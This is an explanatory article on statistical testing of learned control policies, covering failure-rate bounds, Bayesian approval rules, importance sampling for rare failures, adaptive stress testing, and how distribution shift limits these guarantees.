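CORE-RL is a test procedure for a buyer who receives a controller as a sealed program and can only feed it readings and record its commands. A run counts as a failure if the controller doesn't complete the task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget. Counting both as failures keeps a controller from looking safe only because its runs end early, or successful only because it ignores the safety limit.

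GS and colleagues tested four algorithms on three simulated tasks. A four-legged robot had to run without going too fast, and a car and a simpler point-shaped robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The algorithms were PPO, its predecessor TRPO, and a version of each that penalises safety costs during training. Each controller ran for 10,000 episodes in every setting of several grids. Some grids combined levels of sensor and motor noise, and others changed the dynamics, delays or layout. A controller passed a setting if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. The bounds had to hold for all the settings in a grid together with 90% confidence, so in a grid of nine settings, each bound was allowed only a ninth of the 10% chance of error.

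Even without disturbances, only two of the twelve controllers passed. The TRPO controller for the four-legged robot failed the task in 1.5% of runs but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. The car controller trained with TRPO and a safety penalty failed in 4.6% of runs, and its bound of 5.1% was just above the limit. Without the correction for nine settings, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the controller would have passed.

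The car controller trained with standard PPO shows how unevenly disturbances can affect reliability:

| Condition | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| No disturbance | 19.5% |
| Mass and friction changed by up to 25% | 18.2–21.6% |
| Dynamics redrawn for each run, at a randomisation level of 50% | 19.8% |
| Commands delayed by five steps | 12.4% |
| Sensor noise, 5% of each reading's range | 74.5% |
| Sensor noise, 10% of each reading's range | 83.7% |
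| Layout mildly changed | 90.9% |
| Layout strongly changed | 68.3% |

Sensor noise raised failures far more than the tested changes in dynamics did. The sizes of these disturbances are not comparable, so this doesn't show that dynamics matter less in general. The failure rates for the two changed layouts show that a severity label can be a poor guide to how often controllers fail. The delay made failures rarer, and GS and colleagues don't explain why. They trained each controller only once, so the decisions apply to these twelve controllers and not to the algorithms in general.

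They also bound the average return, using Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that returns lie in a known range from a to b. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true mean ≥ observed mean − (b − a) √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ).

The best controller of the point-shaped robot had an observed mean reward of 21.7, but the guaranteed lower bound on its mean reward was −278. The published figures imply that the bound assumed a reward range of 20,000 units, so the margin was still 300 after 10,000 runs. The upper bound on the same controller's failure rate was 3.3%, only 0.4 percentage points above the observed rate. A high success probability is therefore much easier to certify than a high expected reward when rewards can vary widely.

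### Bayesian approval of landing controllers

A 95% confidence level limits how often the test accepts bad controllers. It isn't the probability that a particular controller is good, which also depends on what the user believed before the test. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After each run, the method calculates q, the probability that the success rate is at least 95% given the results so far. It approves the controller if q reaches 0.95, rejects it if q falls to 0.05, and otherwise tests again. It makes no decision before run 30 and stops at run 100.

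After N runs without a failure,

q = 1 − 0.95^(N + 1),

which reaches 0.95 after 58 runs. The Clopper–Pearson test needs 59. With one failure, the numbers are 92 and 93. The uniform prior has the same effect as one extra successful run, so the two methods nearly always agree on a test of fixed length.

The controllers had to land a simulated aircraft-like vehicle. A landing counted as safe only if the vehicle's position, speeds and pitch angle were within set limits and both legs touched the ground. The table shows five of the twelve controllers, including one trained with SAC.

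| Controller | Success rate | q | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 2 million training steps | 89.8% | 0.01 | Reject |
| PPO, 4 million | 78.9% | 0.00 | Reject |
| PPO, 7 million | 94.1% | 0.24 | Undecided |
| PPO, 10 million | 95.7% | 0.57 | Undecided |
| SAC, 2 million | 99.0% | 0.96 | Approve |

A user who accepted every controller with an observed success rate of at least 95% would have approved PPO after 10 million steps. If its true success rate is 95.7%, a fixed-length test would need about 2,700 runs to have a 50% chance of approving it.

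Jiang and Yang report that some high-reward landings were unsafe. They also report that reward generally rose during training, but the success rate fell by 11 percentage points between 2 and 4 million steps. This suggests that some controllers ranked differently by reward than by reliability, but Jiang and Yang don't identify a pair in which the controller with the higher reward was less reliable.

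The approval rule checks q after every run, which gives a bad controller more than one chance to pass. A controller with a success rate just below 95% can pass at run 58 with no failures or at run 92 with one, and its total chance of approval is about 8%. Alamo and colleagues avoid this problem by lengthening the test after each attempt. The reported approval of SAC at run 74 is also inconsistent with the rule, which can approve a controller only at run 58 or run 92 within the first 100 runs.

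### Searching for rare failures

Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand, and it fell about once in 110,000 runs. Random testing would need more than 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of producing at least one fall, which is more runs than the training took.

They therefore trained a network to predict failures from the starting position. The finished controller failed too rarely to provide examples, so they trained the network on falls by weaker versions from earlier in the same training. The search drew many starting positions, ran the controller only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the controller failed. In the median case, it found a fall after 33 runs, whereas replaying the starting positions that had caused falls during training took about 10,000.

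A search of this kind finds failures but doesn't measure how common they are. Importance sampling does both. The user draws test conditions x from a distribution q(x) that favours dangerous ones, and corrects for this with weights:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ w(x_i) × (1 if run i fails, otherwise 0), with w(x) = D(x)/q(x).

Suppose 1% of all poles are very long, and a cart-pole controller fails on 10% of the very long poles and never on the others. Its failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 random runs contain one failure on average. If half of the 1,000 runs use very long poles instead, each of those runs has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The test then contains about 50 failures, and the estimated failure rate is still 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%. The typical error of the estimate falls from about 100% of the failure rate to about 14%.

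Using importance sampling, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 runs to estimate the humanoid controller's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability, compared with 510,000 for random testing. They also used both methods to choose the most reliable of 50 controllers. Random testing found no failures for 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those. Importance sampling selected a controller that was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing selected.

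The estimate is correct on average only if q gives some probability to every condition in which the controller can fail (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). If the cart-pole test contained only very long poles, it would miss any failures with short ones. If q makes some failure conditions possible but very rare, most tests miss them and give too low an estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) therefore mixes ordinary runs with dangerous ones, which limits the weights. If half of the runs come from D, no weight can exceed 2.

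Disturbances that act at every step make the weights harder to control, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its steps. If the test doubles the probability of each disturbance that occurs in a 20-step run, the run's weight is about one in a million. Delecki and colleagues train a network to choose the distribution of disturbances based on the current state, and report more accurate estimates than earlier methods on four simulated systems.

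In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a real robot arm failed to put a banana on a plate. From 50 trials, they estimated a failure rate of 11%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%. Six failures in 50 ordinary trials would give a wider interval, from about 5% to 24%. But the importance weights were so uneven that the 50 trials had an effective sample size of only about 12. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling the recorded trials, which can't account for heavily weighted failures that never occurred in the test.

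### The most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. A reinforcement-learning algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulator. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states its task as

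maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t being a failure,

where the actions a are the disturbances. The condition on probability matters because a failure is almost always possible. Another car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, for example, but a designer learns more from a collision that ordinary sensor noise could cause. A variant of the method searches for cases in which a new system fails and the old one doesn't.

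The probability of the most likely failure can be far below the total failure rate. If a million different sequences each cause a failure with a probability of one in a billion, the controller fails once in 1,000 runs. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that a search for the most likely failure also tends to find the same type of failure repeatedly, and that it finds some failures no controller could avoid. They add knowledge about the task to the search to find more varied and useful failures. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the controller is safe.

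### When the conditions change

All these bounds and estimates apply only to the distribution D that the user specified. Suppose a walking robot always falls on wet floors and never on dry ones. If 4% of the test floors are wet, a large enough test will certify a reliability of 95%. If 30% of the floors are wet in winter, the robot's reliability drops to 70%.

A smooth change in a physical parameter can have a similar effect. The earlier cart-pole controller works with poles between 0.8 and 1.2 metres long. It was about 95% reliable when pole lengths had a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the mean rises to 1.1 metres, its reliability drops to 84%, and at 1.2 metres it drops to 50%.

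As with CVaR, part of the guarantee still holds if the user can limit how much more common any condition will become. If no condition becomes more than three times as common, the 5% bound on failures rises to 15%. With a limit of 20 times, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The guarantee also does not cover conditions that never occur under D. In the CORE-RL tests, the four-legged robot trained with TRPO and a safety penalty failed in 0.8% of runs without disturbances, and the upper bound of 1.0% was correct for noise-free sensors. With sensor noise at 5% of each reading's range, the robot failed in 92% of runs.

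If each condition has its own bound, the result doesn't depend on how common the conditions are. With three types of floor, 80 runs without a failure on each would show, with 95% confidence for all three together, that the robot fails at most 5% of the time on every type. Its reliability is then at least 95% for any mixture of the three. This takes 240 runs instead of 59. The robot in the example would fail on its first wet floor, and the user would know to keep it off wet floors. The conditions that a controller passes form what GS and colleagues call its operational design domain.

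However, the number of conditions grows quickly with the number of dynamics parameters. Three values for each of ten parameters give 59,049 combinations. Bounds at two values of a parameter also don't cover the values between them, unless the user knows how fast the failure rate can change. And to stay within the certified domain, the user must be able to recognise the current condition, which is easy for a wet floor but harder for a worn motor.
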